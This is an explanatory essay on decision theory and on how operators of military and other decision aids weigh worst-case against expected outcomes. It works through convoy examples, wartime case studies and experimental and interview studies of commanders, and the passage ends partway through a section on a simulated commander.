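# Worst-case and expected-outcome reasoning among operators of automated decision aids

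## Two ways to judge an uncertain option

A decision aid is a computer system that analyses a situation and recommends an action, but leaves the choice to a person. A military staff may use one to pick a supply route, or a hospital to pick a treatment. The operator is the person who must act on the recommendation, change it or reject it. The aid needs a rule for comparing options whose outcomes are uncertain. One common rule averages the possible results of each option, giving more weight to the likelier ones, and recommends the option with the best average. An operator may instead look first at how badly each option could end. Decision theory defines both ways of judging exactly, along with several that lie between them.

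In a hypothetical case, a convoy of 20 trucks has to reach a forward base by a coastal road or a mountain road, and its losses depend on how strongly the enemy holds the area. The staff estimate a 0.7 probability of a light enemy presence, 0.2 of a medium one and 0.1 of a heavy one.

| Trucks lost | Light (0.7) | Medium (0.2) | Heavy (0.1) | Expected loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal road | 1 | 3 | 12 | 2.5 | 12 |
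| Mountain road | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.1 | 5 |

Each road is a course of action, the military term for a plan that a commander can choose. An aid that compares averages recommends the coast road, which loses 2.5 trucks on average against 4.1 on the mountain road. An operator who accepts every figure in the table but compares worst cases chooses the mountain road, where the worst case is 5 trucks lost against 12 on the coast.

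Some choices need no such rule. If the coastal convoy lost fewer trucks whatever the enemy did, the coast would dominate the mountain, and hardly any theorist would defend taking the mountain road. Here the coast is better under a light or medium enemy presence and the mountain is better under a heavy one, so neither dominates. Manski (2019) writes in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions* that there is "no clearly best way to choose" in such cases, and decision theorists have proposed several rules for them.

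### Rules that weigh outcomes by probability

Write v(a, s) for the value of what happens if the operator takes option a and the state of the world turns out to be s, and p(s) for the probability of that state. In the convoy case the states are the three levels of enemy presence, and the value is the number of trucks lost with a minus sign in front, so that higher is better. The expected value of an option is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

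EV(a) = Σ p(s) × v(a, s)

Σ stands for the sum over all states. For the coastal road, the sum is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 12, or 2.5 trucks lost.

Until the eighteenth century most scholars took expected value to be the right standard for risky choices. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), a review of research for the designers of military simulations, explains why they gave it up. Insurance is the plainest trouble. A premium has to exceed the expected loss, or the insurer could not make a profit, so a person who went by expected value would never buy a policy. Most people do buy, because they will pay extra to avoid a catastrophe. Daniel Bernoulli's remedy was to average how much each outcome matters to the person, and no longer the bare amount. The result is expected utility:

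EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(v(a, s))

The utility function u converts an amount into a measure of how much it matters. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern listed a few consistency conditions on a person's preferences between gambles (for example, that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). They proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function u.

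The shape of u can change which road has the higher expected utility. If the harm grows with the square of the number of trucks lost, a loss of 12 trucks is 144 times as bad as a loss of one. The coastal road then scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 144 = 16.9 units of harm, and the mountain road scores the same, 0.7 × 16 + 0.2 × 16 + 0.1 × 25 = 16.9. With cubes instead of squares, the mountain road is better, at 70 units against 179. Expected utility alone also favours the mountain road if the base needs at least ten trucks for its operation to go ahead and nothing else matters to the operator. At least 15 trucks always get through over the mountain, while the coastal road carries a 10 per cent chance that only eight arrive. An operator who avoids the coast may therefore have weighed every probability in the table.

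### Rules that do without probabilities

Maximin picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad:

choose the a with the highest value of min v(a, s)

where min takes the lowest figure over all states. Applied to losses, the same rule bears the name minimax, since it looks for the smallest maximum loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used it for two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so that each player must expect the reply that hurts most. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, carried it over to statistics. He treated a decision under unknown conditions as a game of this kind, in effect with nature as the opponent, and defined minimax solutions as those that minimise the maximum risk. With a convoy the opponent is real, and an enemy who learns the route can move troops to it. But the rule gives the same answer whether or not anyone is trying to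 do harm. It would still send the trucks over the mountain if the chance of a heavy presence were one in a thousand.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a variant in 1951. The regret of an option in a given state is the gap between its result and the best result available in that state:

R(a, s) = (highest v of any option in s) − v(a, s)

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The mountain convoy loses three more trucks than the coastal convoy under a light presence and one more under a medium presence. Under a heavy presence, the coastal convoy loses seven more. The largest regret is therefore 7 for the coast and 3 for the mountain, so minimax regret chooses the mountain, as maximin does. The two rules can disagree. If the coastal convoy lost 7 trucks under a heavy presence instead of 12, its largest regret would fall to 2 and minimax regret would choose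 the coast. Maximin would still choose the mountain, because its worst case is 5 lost trucks, compared with 7 for the coast.

Maximin is an extreme, and the economist Leonid Hurwicz softened it in the same year. His rule scores an option by its worst and its best outcome together:

H(a) = w × (worst v) + (1 − w) × (best v)

The pessimism weight, w, is a number between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the rule is maximin, and at w = 0 only the best outcome counts. In trucks lost, the coastal road scores 12w + 1 × (1 − w), or 1 + 11w, and the mountain road scores 5w + 4 × (1 − w), or 4 + w. The two scores are equal at w = 0.3. An operator with w above 0.3 takes the mountain road, so even a fairly optimistic operator, with w = 0.4, chooses the same road as a strict worst-case planner.

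Hurwicz's rule uses only an option's best and worst outcomes. If the coastal convoy lost 11 trucks instead of 3 to a medium presence, its score would be the same. Hurwicz, later with Kenneth Arrow, derived this property from conditions that seem harmless for someone with no idea of the probabilities, even though the property itself looks like a defect. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simple version of the proof, which uses three conditions. The ranking should not depend on which state carries which outcome, or on whether two states with the same outcome count as one state or two. An option that does at least as well as another in every state should also rank at least as high.

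Suppose one option loses 1, 12 and 12 trucks in the three states, and another loses 12, 1 and 1. If the last two states are merged, the options become "1, 12" and "12, 1", which differ only in their labels, so they are equally good. Relabelling also makes "12, 1, 1" as good as "1, 1, 12". Hence "1, 12, 12" and "1, 1, 12" are equally good. The actual coastal road, with losses of 1, 3 and 12, lies between them state by state, so it must be equally good too, and its middle loss makes no difference. A staff with any intelligence about the enemy would reject the first condition, because it has some reason to think a light presence more likely than a heavy one. The argument applies only to complete ignorance, and a convoy staff is rarely in that position. Also in 1951, Milnor studied various criteria for such games axiomatically in *Games Against Nature*.

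### Known probabilities and ambiguity

So far the staff have either had exact probabilities or worked without any. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes several conditions and notes that authors define the boundaries differently. Under risk, the decision maker knows the probabilities, as with a fair die. Under ignorance, the decision maker knows nothing about which state is more likely. Under ambiguity, the decision maker knows something about the probabilities but cannot determine them exactly. An intelligence officer who puts the chance of an attack at "40 to 70 per cent" is reporting an ambiguous probability.

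One school holds that the middle ground needs no separate rule. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) built a theory of personal probability, in which probabilities express a person's own degrees of belief. If the person's preferences between uncertain options satisfy Savage's postulates, an observer can infer probabilities and a utility function from those preferences and describe the person as maximising expected utility. On this view, the staff should settle on their best figure for a heavy presence and calculate with it. The 1972 preface lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

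Daniel Ellsberg doubted that people reason this way, and *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes two choices he devised to illustrate his doubt. In the first, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black. A small minority prefers the unknown urn in both cases.

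The second choice uses a single urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A winning bet pays $100. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but the same people commonly prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both preferences. The first implies that red is more likely than black. The second implies that black is more likely than red, because both bets include yellow.

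The familiar rules for choosing under ignorance also fail to explain this pattern. Each of these bets pays $0 at worst and $100 at best, so people following maximin, or Hurwicz's rule with any pessimism weight, would be indifferent between them. Minimax regret fails because a yellow ball pays the same whichever bet in a pair people choose, so the regrets are identical in the two pairs.

Ellsberg put these hypothetical questions to economists and statisticians under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and respondents chose between bets without a machine recommending one. Their answers are weak evidence about how common the pattern is, but better evidence that it can survive reflection, because a number of respondents, including Savage, kept to their answers after seeing the conflict with the postulates. Ellsberg concluded that people respond to the outcomes, their likelihood,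 and a third feature he named ambiguity, which concerns how far they trust their information about the likelihood. Ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if the reports are unreliable or contradict each other. His examples of things likely to be ambiguous include the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

Maxmin expected utility is a rule made for this condition. The decision maker lists every set of probabilities that seems plausible, computes each option's expected utility under each of them, and picks the option whose lowest figure is highest:

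choose the a with the highest value of min Σ p(s) × u(v(a, s))

where min now runs over the plausible sets of probabilities and no longer over the states. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its axioms in 1989. It fits the common answers to the 90-ball urn. The lowest plausible chance of winning is one third for red and zero for black, one third for "red or yellow" and two thirds for "black or yellow". The minority who seek out the ambiguous bet do not fit it.

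In the convoy example, suppose the staff can say only that the chance of a heavy presence, h, is between 0.05 and 0.35, with light and medium still dividing the rest in a ratio of 7 to 2. The expected loss is then about 1.44 + 10.56h trucks on the coast and 4 + h on the mountain road. Both losses are highest at h = 0.35, where they are about 5.1 trucks on the coast and 4.4 on the mountain road, so maxmin expected utility, counting every truck equally, favors the mountain road. An aid that replaces the range with its midpoint, 0.2, computes losses of 3.6 and 4.2 and recommends the coast. The coast has the lower expected loss only when h is below about 0.27, which is well inside the range, so the staff's information does not settle the choice by itself.

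The rule guards against the worst plausible probabilities rather than the worst outcome. If a reconnaissance flight lowers the upper limit from 0.35 to 0.25, the highest expected losses become 4.1 on the coast and 4.25 on the mountain, so the maxmin expected utility choice changes to the coast. The maximin choice would not change, because 12 trucks could still be lost. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, shows that maxmin expected utility is the same as ordinary expected utility when only one set of probabilities is plausible, and the same as maximin when all sets are.

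With more than two options, the rule can also pick one that would not maximise expected utility under any single probability in the range. In an example by Troffaes, a coin lands heads with a probability between 28 and 70 per cent, and the player chooses among six gambles. Depending on the exact probability, expected utility favours a gamble that pays 4 on tails, one that pays 4 on heads, or one that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Maxmin expected utility picks a different gamble, which pays 2.35 either way. If the payoffs already measure utility, no revised estimate of the coin's probability could explain why a person takes the safe 2.35. A choice of the convoy's mountain road could come from either rule, because a high enough estimate of h makes it the better road on average.

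Ellsberg's own rule was milder. It averages the expected utility under the person's best estimate and the lowest expected utility in the plausible range, weighting the first by the person's confidence in the estimate. For a staff whose best estimate is the midpoint, the coast scores higher when confidence is above about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the summary of the RAND version of the paper, Ellsberg wrote that people who follow such a rule act as if the worst outcomes were "somewhat more likely" than their best estimates implied, though they do not expect the worst.

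### Which rule people use, should use, and build into an aid

Decision theorists distinguish the study of how people choose, which Bradley calls descriptive, from the normative study of how they ought to choose. With a decision aid, there is also the design question of which rule the software applies. People arguing about operators and machines often shift from one of these questions to another.

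Observations of how people choose are easy to misread. The National Research Council describes a commander who must move 50 badly wounded soldiers across a battlefield, with an even chance of losing them all on the way. Beyond the battlefield, a guarded mountain road leads to a small clinic where 40 would survive. A highway leads to a full hospital where all 50 would survive, but with a 10 per cent chance that an ambush kills everyone. Before setting out, the commander may well plan to take the highway. Research on gambles suggests that many commanders, once across the battlefield, would change their minds and take the mountain road. This switch violates expected utility, since both plans carried the same risk on the battlefield. Psychologists explain it by the extra weight people give to an outcome that is certain.

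A worst-case planner who used averages to break ties would make the same switch. Before the battlefield, everyone could die under either plan, so the planner would choose the highway for its better average. After it, the planner would choose the road that guarantees 40 survivors over the one that doesn't guarantee any. The switch therefore has two possible explanations. The experiments behind this pattern also used sums of money, not wounded soldiers.

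How people ought to choose is a matter for argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory and counts imprecise probabilities and risk aversion among four major challenges to it. Whether operators follow expected utility or plan against the worst case is a separate question from which they should do, and answering one does not answer the other. Ellsberg noticed that he and Savage could have different interests in the same violations of Savage's postulates. His own interest was mainly whether the postulates predict what people choose on reflection, and Savage's was whether people should accept them as norms.

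An aid's decision rule is part of its design and is not evidence of how its operators decide. Software that ranks routes by the average number of trucks lost applies expected value, whether or not its designers ever discussed the choice. They could have given large losses extra weight, or used a floor rule, which first removes the options too likely to end in disaster and then picks the one with the best average from the rest.

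The difference matters most when an operator overrides the aid, that is, acts against its recommendation. When the aid proposes the coast and the operator sends the convoy over the mountain, the operator may be following maximin, minimax regret, or Hurwicz's rule with a pessimism weight above 0.3. Expected utility with a steep enough penalty for large losses also favours the mountain road, as does maxmin expected utility if the operator thinks the probability of a heavy presence is a wide range rather than 0.1. The operator may also use the same rule as the aid but doubt its data. If the probability of a heavy presence is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the expected losses are 4.6 trucks on the coast and 4.3 on the mountain, so expected value also favours the mountain road.

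## The view that operators plan against the worst case

When an operator overrides an aid and takes the mountain road, the simplest explanation is that the operator wanted to rule out losing 12 trucks, which is worse than losing 5. The case for this view is strongest for military operators, because they learn to plan around what an enemy could do to them and they face opponents who are trying to do it.

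### Planning against what the enemy can do

In the years after the Second World War, American officers learned a standard procedure for command decisions, the Estimate of the Situation. The commander stated the mission, listed the courses of action open to each side, worked through how each of his own would fare against each of the enemy's, compared the results and decided. Under this doctrine, he had to choose the course that promised the most success given the enemy's capabilities, meaning everything the enemy was able to do, and not the enemy's probable intentions.

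Haywood (1950), in *Military Decision and the Mathematical Theory of Games*, identified this procedure with maximin. Haywood, a colonel who had written a thesis on the subject at the Air War College, observed that a commander who has finished the estimate can write it out as a table. In his example each side has three courses of action:

| Own course of action | Enemy course 1 | Enemy course 2 | Enemy course 3 | Worst result |
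|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | Excellent | Excellent | Failure |
| 2 | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| 3 | Excellent | Defeat | Superior | Defeat |

"Failure" means that the mission fails but the forces survive, and "defeat" means that the enemy beats the forces as well. Haywood thought the doctrine plainly selected the second course, because it guarantees the commander at least a fair result.

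The entries are words, which are enough for maximin because it uses only their order. To take an average, the commander would need a number for how much better "superior" is than "fair", and a probability for each column. A staff without reliable figures of either kind can still compare worst cases, which is a practical reason for officers to do so.

Haywood's identification of the doctrine with maximin depends on how one reads it. The course that "promises to be most successful" could also mean the one most likely to succeed, which would make the choice depend on probabilities. The naval planning manual he cited also had a test of acceptability, which required the results to be worth the estimated losses. If no course of action passed, the commander reported to his superior, who might change the mission or accept the loss of the entire force. An organisation that can knowingly accept such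 a loss does not follow maximin at every level.

Haywood did not admire the rule. He called it the most conservative way for a commander to decide, suited to a country with unquestioned military supremacy. He noted that bolder American commanders had relied partly on their estimates of what the enemy intended to do. Although his article is good evidence of what the service schools taught, it does little to show that commanders in the field followed that teaching.

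Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, applied the analysis to two decisions of the Second World War. One concerned the American reserves near Avranches in Normandy in 1944. The other, the Battle of the Bismarck Sea, has become a textbook case, and Bainbridge (2016), in *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea*, sets out the facts. Early in 1943, American commanders knew from radio intercepts that a Japanese fleet would sail from Rabaul to Lae, a voyage of three days. They did not know whether it would pass north or south of the island of New Britain. They could scout both routes but guard only one, and moving the aircraft to the other route would take a day. On the northern route, cloud would hide the fleet for the first day. These facts give the following numbers of days on which the aircraft could attack:

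| Days of air attack | Fleet goes north | Fleet goes south | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft guard the north | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Aircraft guard the south | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If both routes are equally likely, the two American options both average two days. Maximin breaks the tie in favour of the north. The Americans guarded the north, found the fleet there, and sank all the troop transports and half of the armed escorts.

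The choice still does not show which rule the commander followed. For the Japanese, the northern route was never worse than the southern one and could spare them two days of attack, so an American commander had good reason to expect them there. Guarding the north gives the better average outcome whenever the chance that the fleet goes north is above one half. Any such reading of a battle depends partly on what the commander knew at the time, which can take decades to come out. According to *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, facts revealed long after Haywood wrote add to what is known about his historical case and bear on the core of his paper.

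The US Army's 1997 field manual directed staffs to estimate an enemy's intentions as well as its capabilities, as Cantwell (2003) notes in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*. Similarly, staffs commonly prepare for both the enemy's most dangerous course of action and its most likely one. This requires them to consider both the worst case and probability, but leaves open how much weight to give each.

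Cantwell, an army lieutenant colonel, still wanted commanders to plan on capabilities first, since a commander who has prepared for the worst should face few bad surprises. He repeated Haywood's example of Pearl Harbor, where American planning had not allowed for Japan's ability to bomb Hawaii. He conceded that commanders seldom have enough forces to cover everything the enemy could do and still concentrate against him.

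Cantwell's main historical example does not fit the worst-case view well. He ranked 24 possible results of the Tannenberg campaign of 1914 from 1 (worst for Germany) to 24 (best). A defence along the river Vistula could do no worse than rank 9, so it was the maximin choice. An attack in the south could end in the worst result. The Germans attacked in the south and won. However, the ranks are Cantwell's, and the German commanders may have thought the bad outcomes too unlikely to matter. They were also under political pressure not to withdraw, which his table leaves out.

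### Why an opponent makes the rule reasonable

A storm does not move to the road that a convoy has chosen, but an enemy can. Suppose the enemy has one ambush party and must place it on one of the two roads before the convoy leaves:

| Trucks lost | Ambush on the coast | Ambush on the mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal road | 12 | 1 |
| Mountain road | 4 | 5 |

If the enemy party has so far been on the coast one time in five, the average loss is 3.2 trucks by the coast and 4.8 over the mountain, and an aid that compares averages recommends the coast. After a few convoys take the coast road, the enemy keeps the party there and each later convoy loses 12 trucks. The figure of one in five was correct for an enemy who did not yet know what the staff would do. An operator who always takes the mountain road never loses more than 5 trucks per convoy, even if the enemy reads the order in advance.

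Maximin suits this condition. As Haywood explained in the 1950 article, it is the best strategy for a player who must announce his choice before his opponent moves. A staff that can keep its choice secret can do slightly better by choosing at random.

Let c be the probability that the convoy takes the coast. If the ambush is on the coast, the expected loss is 12c + 4(1 − c), or 4 + 8c trucks. If it is on the mountain, the expected loss is c + 5(1 − c), or 5 − 4c. The enemy would prefer whichever loss is larger, so the staff do best by making the two equal, at c = 1/12. They can do this by drawing one of twelve cards before each convoy and taking the coast only if they draw the one marked card. They then expect to lose about 4.67 trucks wherever the ambush is. Game theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy. Von Neumann proved that each side has a best mixed strategy in every two-sided game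 where one side's gain is the other's loss. When Haywood replaced the words in his own table with numbers, maximin guaranteed the commander 0.5, while taking the first course of action one time in five and the second otherwise guaranteed an average of 0.6.

The guarantee covers only the average. If the marked card comes up on a day when the ambush is on the coast, the convoy loses 12 trucks, which is the outcome a strict worst-case planner set out to avoid. The minimax solution is calculated for the worst of the enemy's choices but averages over the staff's own cards, so an operator who accepts it is already weighing some outcomes by probability. Cantwell also objects that a long-run average means little in battle, because commanders rarely meet the same situation twice. Convoys and flights do repeat, though, and Haywood thought in 1954 that mixed strategies might be most useful to small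 units.

Planning against the worst case can increase average losses. If the enemy really does stay on the coast only one time in five, the card-drawing staff still lose 4.67 trucks on average, about 1.5 more than if every convoy took the coast. The argument also assumes that the enemy gains whatever the convoy loses, which is not always true. Cantwell points to the Gulf War, after which the allies claimed to have met all their objectives, while the Iraqi government, still in power, also saw the outcome as a victory. Similarly, an ambush party that mainly wants to get home safely may avoid the place where it could do the most damage. Many civilian operators have no opponent at all, so a doctor who plans against the worst case when treating a disease needs some other justification.

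### How people play against an attacker

Whether people actually play such games by the minimax solution is something an experiment can test. Moisan and Gonzalez (2017), in *Security under Uncertainty*, recruited 927 Americans online to defend against a computer attacker for 100 rounds. The participants were not trained operators, they earned 88 cents on average, and they chose between two options without a machine's recommendation. In each round the defender could keep watch or do nothing, and the attacker could attack or do nothing. The screen showed only neutral labels, such as "opponent" and "option A". In the simplest version the defender's points were as follows:

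| Defender's points | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watch | +3 | −2 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |

Under simple maximin, the operator always keeps watch, because the worst result is then −2 instead of −10. The minimax solution in mixed strategies is to watch at random two-thirds of the time, which limits the average loss to 1.33 points a round whatever the attacker does.

In the first round, 65 per cent of the people who saw these payoffs kept watch, close enough to the predicted 66.7 per cent that the difference could easily be chance. The match is limited evidence for the prediction, because each person made only one first choice. The figure therefore describes the group, and it would be the same if two thirds of people always watched and one third never did. The result also counts against simple maximin, because about a third of the participants risked the 10-point loss.

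Another version of the game is a sharper test of this view because watching could fail. A defender who was watching when attacked lost 10 points with probability 0.35 and otherwise gained 10. The average was still 3 points, but the worst result of watching was now −10, the same as for doing nothing. The share of participants who watched in the first round rose to 75 per cent, even though a person who looked only at worst results would no longer have had a reason to watch. The share was 72 per cent among participants who were not told the probability, so not knowing the odds did little to deter people.

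Over the 100 rounds, the participants' choices came to depend on the attacker they faced. One attacker struck at random half the time, which makes constant watching the best reply, and people watched in 82 per cent of rounds. Another followed its own minimax mix and attacked in two rounds out of fifteen. Both options have the same average outcome against this attacker, and the proportion of people who chose to watch fell to 44 per cent within 20 rounds. A third attacker predicted each defender's next move from past moves. Against it, people watched in 67 per cent of rounds, almost exactly the minimax figure, and switched between options more often.

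Nobody had told the participants which attacker they faced, so someone planning against the worst possible opponent would have played the same way throughout. The participants instead used what they had seen, though not very well. Against the random attacker they averaged 156 points, while constant watching would have earned 250. The experiment therefore gives the worst-case view some support for first moves against an unknown attacker, but much less once people have observed one.

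### What naval commanders report

For *Threat and Control in Military Decision Making*, Waldenström, Ekenberg and Danielsson (2009) interviewed nine current or former officers of the Swedish navy, including a former Chief of Navy, a former Chief of Fleet and two flotilla commanders. Each had led at least ten naval missions, counting exercises. The interviews lasted 30 to 90 minutes and followed the steps of the navy's planning process. The researchers derived 23 questions from the planning manual, including a request to describe how the officer analyses the enemy forces. They did not ask directly for an estimate of risk because no step in the process calls for one. They searched the transcripts for words such as "risk", "threat" and "danger" and based their account on those passages.

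All nine officers treated the enemy as the main source of threat. Six regarded uncertainty as nearly the same as threat, and four used worst-case reasoning to deal with uncertainty. One senior officer described lying in wait and keeping track of where the enemy is and "what the most dangerous thing he can do is".

According to Waldenström and colleagues, a commander who knows exactly which enemy units are present and what they will do perceives a risk equal to the threat from those units. As the information gets worse, the perceived risk rises towards the threat from the worst plausible combination of enemy forces and actions. In their example, two attacking surface ships count as a threat of 4, and one ship with a helicopter counts as a threat of 8, because the helicopter can find targets far beyond the range of the ship's own sensors. A commander who is sure of two ships faces a threat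 of 4, but one who knows only that there are two units starts to plan against 8. If the chance of a helicopter were 25 per cent, the average threat would be only 5.

This pattern predicts that operators will disagree with some decision aids about how to respond to greater uncertainty. Suppose a new report shows that an enemy force may be smaller or larger than the staff thought, but the average threat from each plan stays the same. An aid that works with averages will not change its recommendation, while an operator who reasons like these four officers will become more cautious. The study did not test this, since the officers were describing how they plan and had no machine's recommendation to accept or reject.

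Maximin counts every possible combination, but a commander who plans against the worst "plausible" one must first decide which are too unlikely to count. That decision is a judgement of probability. In the first convoy example, a heavy enemy presence had a probability of 0.1. An operator who finds it plausible compares worst losses of 12 trucks on the coast road and 5 on the mountain road, and takes the mountain road. An operator who dismisses it compares worst losses of 3 and 4, and takes the coast road. Most of the effort in a real decision may go into deciding which combinations to exclude.

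A scenario in the paper raises a related difficulty for this view. A transport ship in open water meets an enemy ship with longer-range weapons, and the commander sends the transport to hide among the islands. Hiding only makes the transport less likely to be sunk, as the researchers point out, and its loss would be just as bad as before. An operator who ignored probabilities would see no gain in hiding, so commanders who act to change the odds must be taking some account of them.

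The interviews have other limits as a test of the worst-case view. The sample was only nine officers, and the four are a minority of it. Nobody observed the officers making actual choices. The Swedish word for uncertainty can also mean insecurity, which may have inflated the link between uncertainty and threat, although the researchers think that officers discussing an operation usually mean uncertainty. They also state that the rule commanders use to choose a course of action is not yet established.

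Waldenström and colleagues have two objections to planning against the worst case. First, a plan built around one extreme threat may work badly against all the others. A convoy that waits for an escort strong enough to beat the largest plausible force, for instance, may arrive too late if the enemy turns out to be weak. Second, a commander with limited forces may have no plan that answers the worst threat, and so nothing to choose. They therefore suggest that a support system should minimise the expected threat instead.

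### Decisions with no good option

Psychologists who study emergencies use the term "least-worst decision", which sounds like maximin. Shortland, Thompson and Alison (2020), in *Police Perfection*, define it as a decision in which every course of action carries high risk and all the expected outcomes seem equally bad. The term describes the decision a person faces and does not specify how the person makes it. If the worst outcomes really are equally bad, maximin ranks the options as equal, and the operator has to choose on some other ground.

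Shortland and colleagues tested 96 senior British police officers with five recorded scenarios, three about police work and two about military operations. The scenarios drew on interviews with soldiers and police officers, and soldiers have taken the same test. In each scenario, officers twice chose between acting to improve the situation and holding back to prevent further harm. On average, they chose to act in about 4.5 of the ten choices. Choosing to act isn't evidence against worst-case planning, because holding back can risk the worse outcome, as when a hostage may die. The researchers measured how long officers took and how difficult they found each choice, but did not ask them to rate the worst outcome of each option. Officers with military experience spent more time assessing the situation, then chose and committed faster. Both worst-case planners and people who weigh probabilities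 could behave this way.

Research on these decisions also considers waiting, an option that simple tables leave out. Shortland and colleagues describe how people facing least-worst choices often put off deciding, and how this can do as much harm as a wrong choice. A worst-case planner therefore also has to consider how badly waiting could end. If the convoy stays in camp, it loses no trucks on the road, but the forward base may run out of ammunition.

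Earlier work that they review found that police officers who could not resolve their uncertainty sometimes deliberately delayed a plan while preparing for worst-case scenarios. Preparing for the worst case is different from choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. A commander can send a convoy along the coast because the average loss is lower there, and still keep a recovery team ready in case of an ambush. Someone who heard the commander discuss the ambush but didn't know which route was chosen might conclude that the commander was following the maximin rule. The four Swedish officers could have been describing either practice.

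## The view that operators weigh outcomes by their probability

On the view that operators weigh outcomes by their probability, they make most of their decisions as if they were maximising expected utility. A naval commander who hides a transport ship among islands, for example, is trying to improve the odds. Hardly anyone who holds this view thinks that officers calculate expected utilities. The view is also compatible with caution, since a person's utility can fall steeply as outcomes get worse.

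### Commanders with two objectives

In *Regulating Autonomous Agents facing Conflicting Objectives*, Smith and Dodd (2011) apply this view to UK military commanders. They argue that commanders should maximise subjective expected utility, Savage's version with personal probabilities. The armed forces give commanders authority to decide in the field, train them to act rationally and expect them to justify their decisions in later reviews. Smith and Dodd add that competent commanders do broadly act this way, which they find surprising because people in some other fields do not. In the version published a year later, Smith and Dodd (2012) wrote that experienced commanders "usually appear to act as if" they maximise subjective expected utility.

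They name one exception. A commander must achieve a tactical objective, such as taking a district, while protecting the wider campaign, for instance by keeping the local population's trust. Sometimes one good option neglects the campaign, another neglects the objective, and none does well on both. In simulated operations of this kind, even experienced commanders may become hypervigilant or suppress the decision.

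Smith and Dodd describe the conflict with a utility function that has two attributes:

U = k₁ × U₁ + k₂ × U₂

U₁ measures tactical success, U₂ measures success for the campaign, and the weights k₁ and k₂ add up to 1. The commander chooses how intensely to engage the enemy. Higher intensity improves the expected tactical result and worsens the expected result for the campaign. The best intensity then depends on a quantity that Smith and Dodd call daring:

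daring = log(k₁ / k₂) + log(range of expected U₁ / range of expected U₂)

The range is the gap between the worst and best results the commander could expect on that objective. Daring therefore rises when the commander cares more about the task, or when concentrating on the task alone would achieve more.

In Smith and Dodd's example, a battle group has to evacuate civilians from two districts of a city and then secure two others. The commander has two units of spare time, say two hours, and must divide them in advance between the two tasks, either of which may be randomly delayed. The tasks have equal weight, and one that overruns its share counts as a complete failure. Under one of the delay distributions they use, the chance that a task given t spare hours finishes in time is (t / (t + λ))², where a larger λ means longer delays. The table compares λ = 0.25, where the median delay per task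 is about 36 minutes, with λ = 3, where it is over seven hours.

| Division of the two hours | Expected utility, short delays | Expected utility, long delays |
|---|---|---|
| All for securing | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| One hour each | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| All for evacuation | 0.40 | 0.08 |

With short delays, the even split is best, and raising the weight on the tactical objective from 0.49 to 0.51 shifts the best division by less than two minutes. With long delays, the even split leaves little chance of finishing either task, and the same change in weight moves both hours from the evacuation to the tactical objective. Two neighbouring commanders with nearly the same values and information could therefore do opposite things. Mathematicians call it a cusp catastrophe when a gradual change in conditions produces a sudden change in the best option.

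Smith and Dodd show that the jump doesn't depend on this particular distribution. If the most likely delays of the two tasks add up to less than the time allowed, a commander can find a compromise that changes smoothly with the weights. They advise senior headquarters to allow enough time for both tasks. They also warn that an enemy could exploit the problem by putting all its effort into obstructing the first evacuation, which would make a confident commander less sure of finishing.

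Maximin gives no guidance in this example. Either task could overrun under any division of the time, so the worst case is always that both fail. A commander who divides the time carefully must be considering how likely the delays are.

However, a sudden switch is consistent with maximising expected utility. When delays are long, a commander who moves both hours after a slight change of mind is still maximising it. Opposite choices by similar commanders therefore do not count against this view, which makes it harder to test. Smith and Dodd also describe a loss of coherence, which is a separate matter. They use a model to identify the situations where this tends to happen, but a perfect maximiser would stay calm in all of them.

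For evidence, they cite experiments with serving and experienced commanders that Dodd, Moffat and colleagues published in 2003 and 2006. Smith, Dodd and Moffat (2008), in *Devolving Command under Conflicting Military Objectives*, also draw on observations of how military personnel reacted in simulated conflicts. These experiments concern commanders' own choices, not their judgments of a machine's recommendation. The 2011 paper is mathematical. It doesn't give a sample size or list of choices, or compare how many choices expected utility and a rival rule would each have predicted.

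Almost any choice fits expected utility if the analyst picks the weights afterwards. Suppose a commander finishes evacuating civilians before securing any districts. A large weight on the campaign would explain this, but Smith and Dodd point out that a commander with equal weights would do the same if he thought the delays came from his own unit's slowness, which would affect both tasks alike. So would one who thought securing the districts counted for nothing until the civilians were out. To test the view, a researcher has to fix the utilities first and then predict a new choice. In experiments on alarms, researchers do this by setting the payoffs themselves.

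### A simulated commander who makes no mistakes

To calculate expected utility, a commander needs probabilities and has to revise them as reports come in. In *Toward the Development of a Predictive Computer Model of Decision Making*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, Middlebrooks and Stankiewicz (2006) worked out how a commander would revise them perfectly. Their simulated commander has to find and destroy an enemy at an unknown location. The commander can send a drone to look at one place or fire artillery at it, and ends the mission by declaring the enemy destroyed. They assumed that the drone reports an enemy 75 per cent of the time when one is there and 20 per cent of the time when none is. A strike on the right place destroys the enemy 75 per cent of the time, but the gunners cannot see the result.

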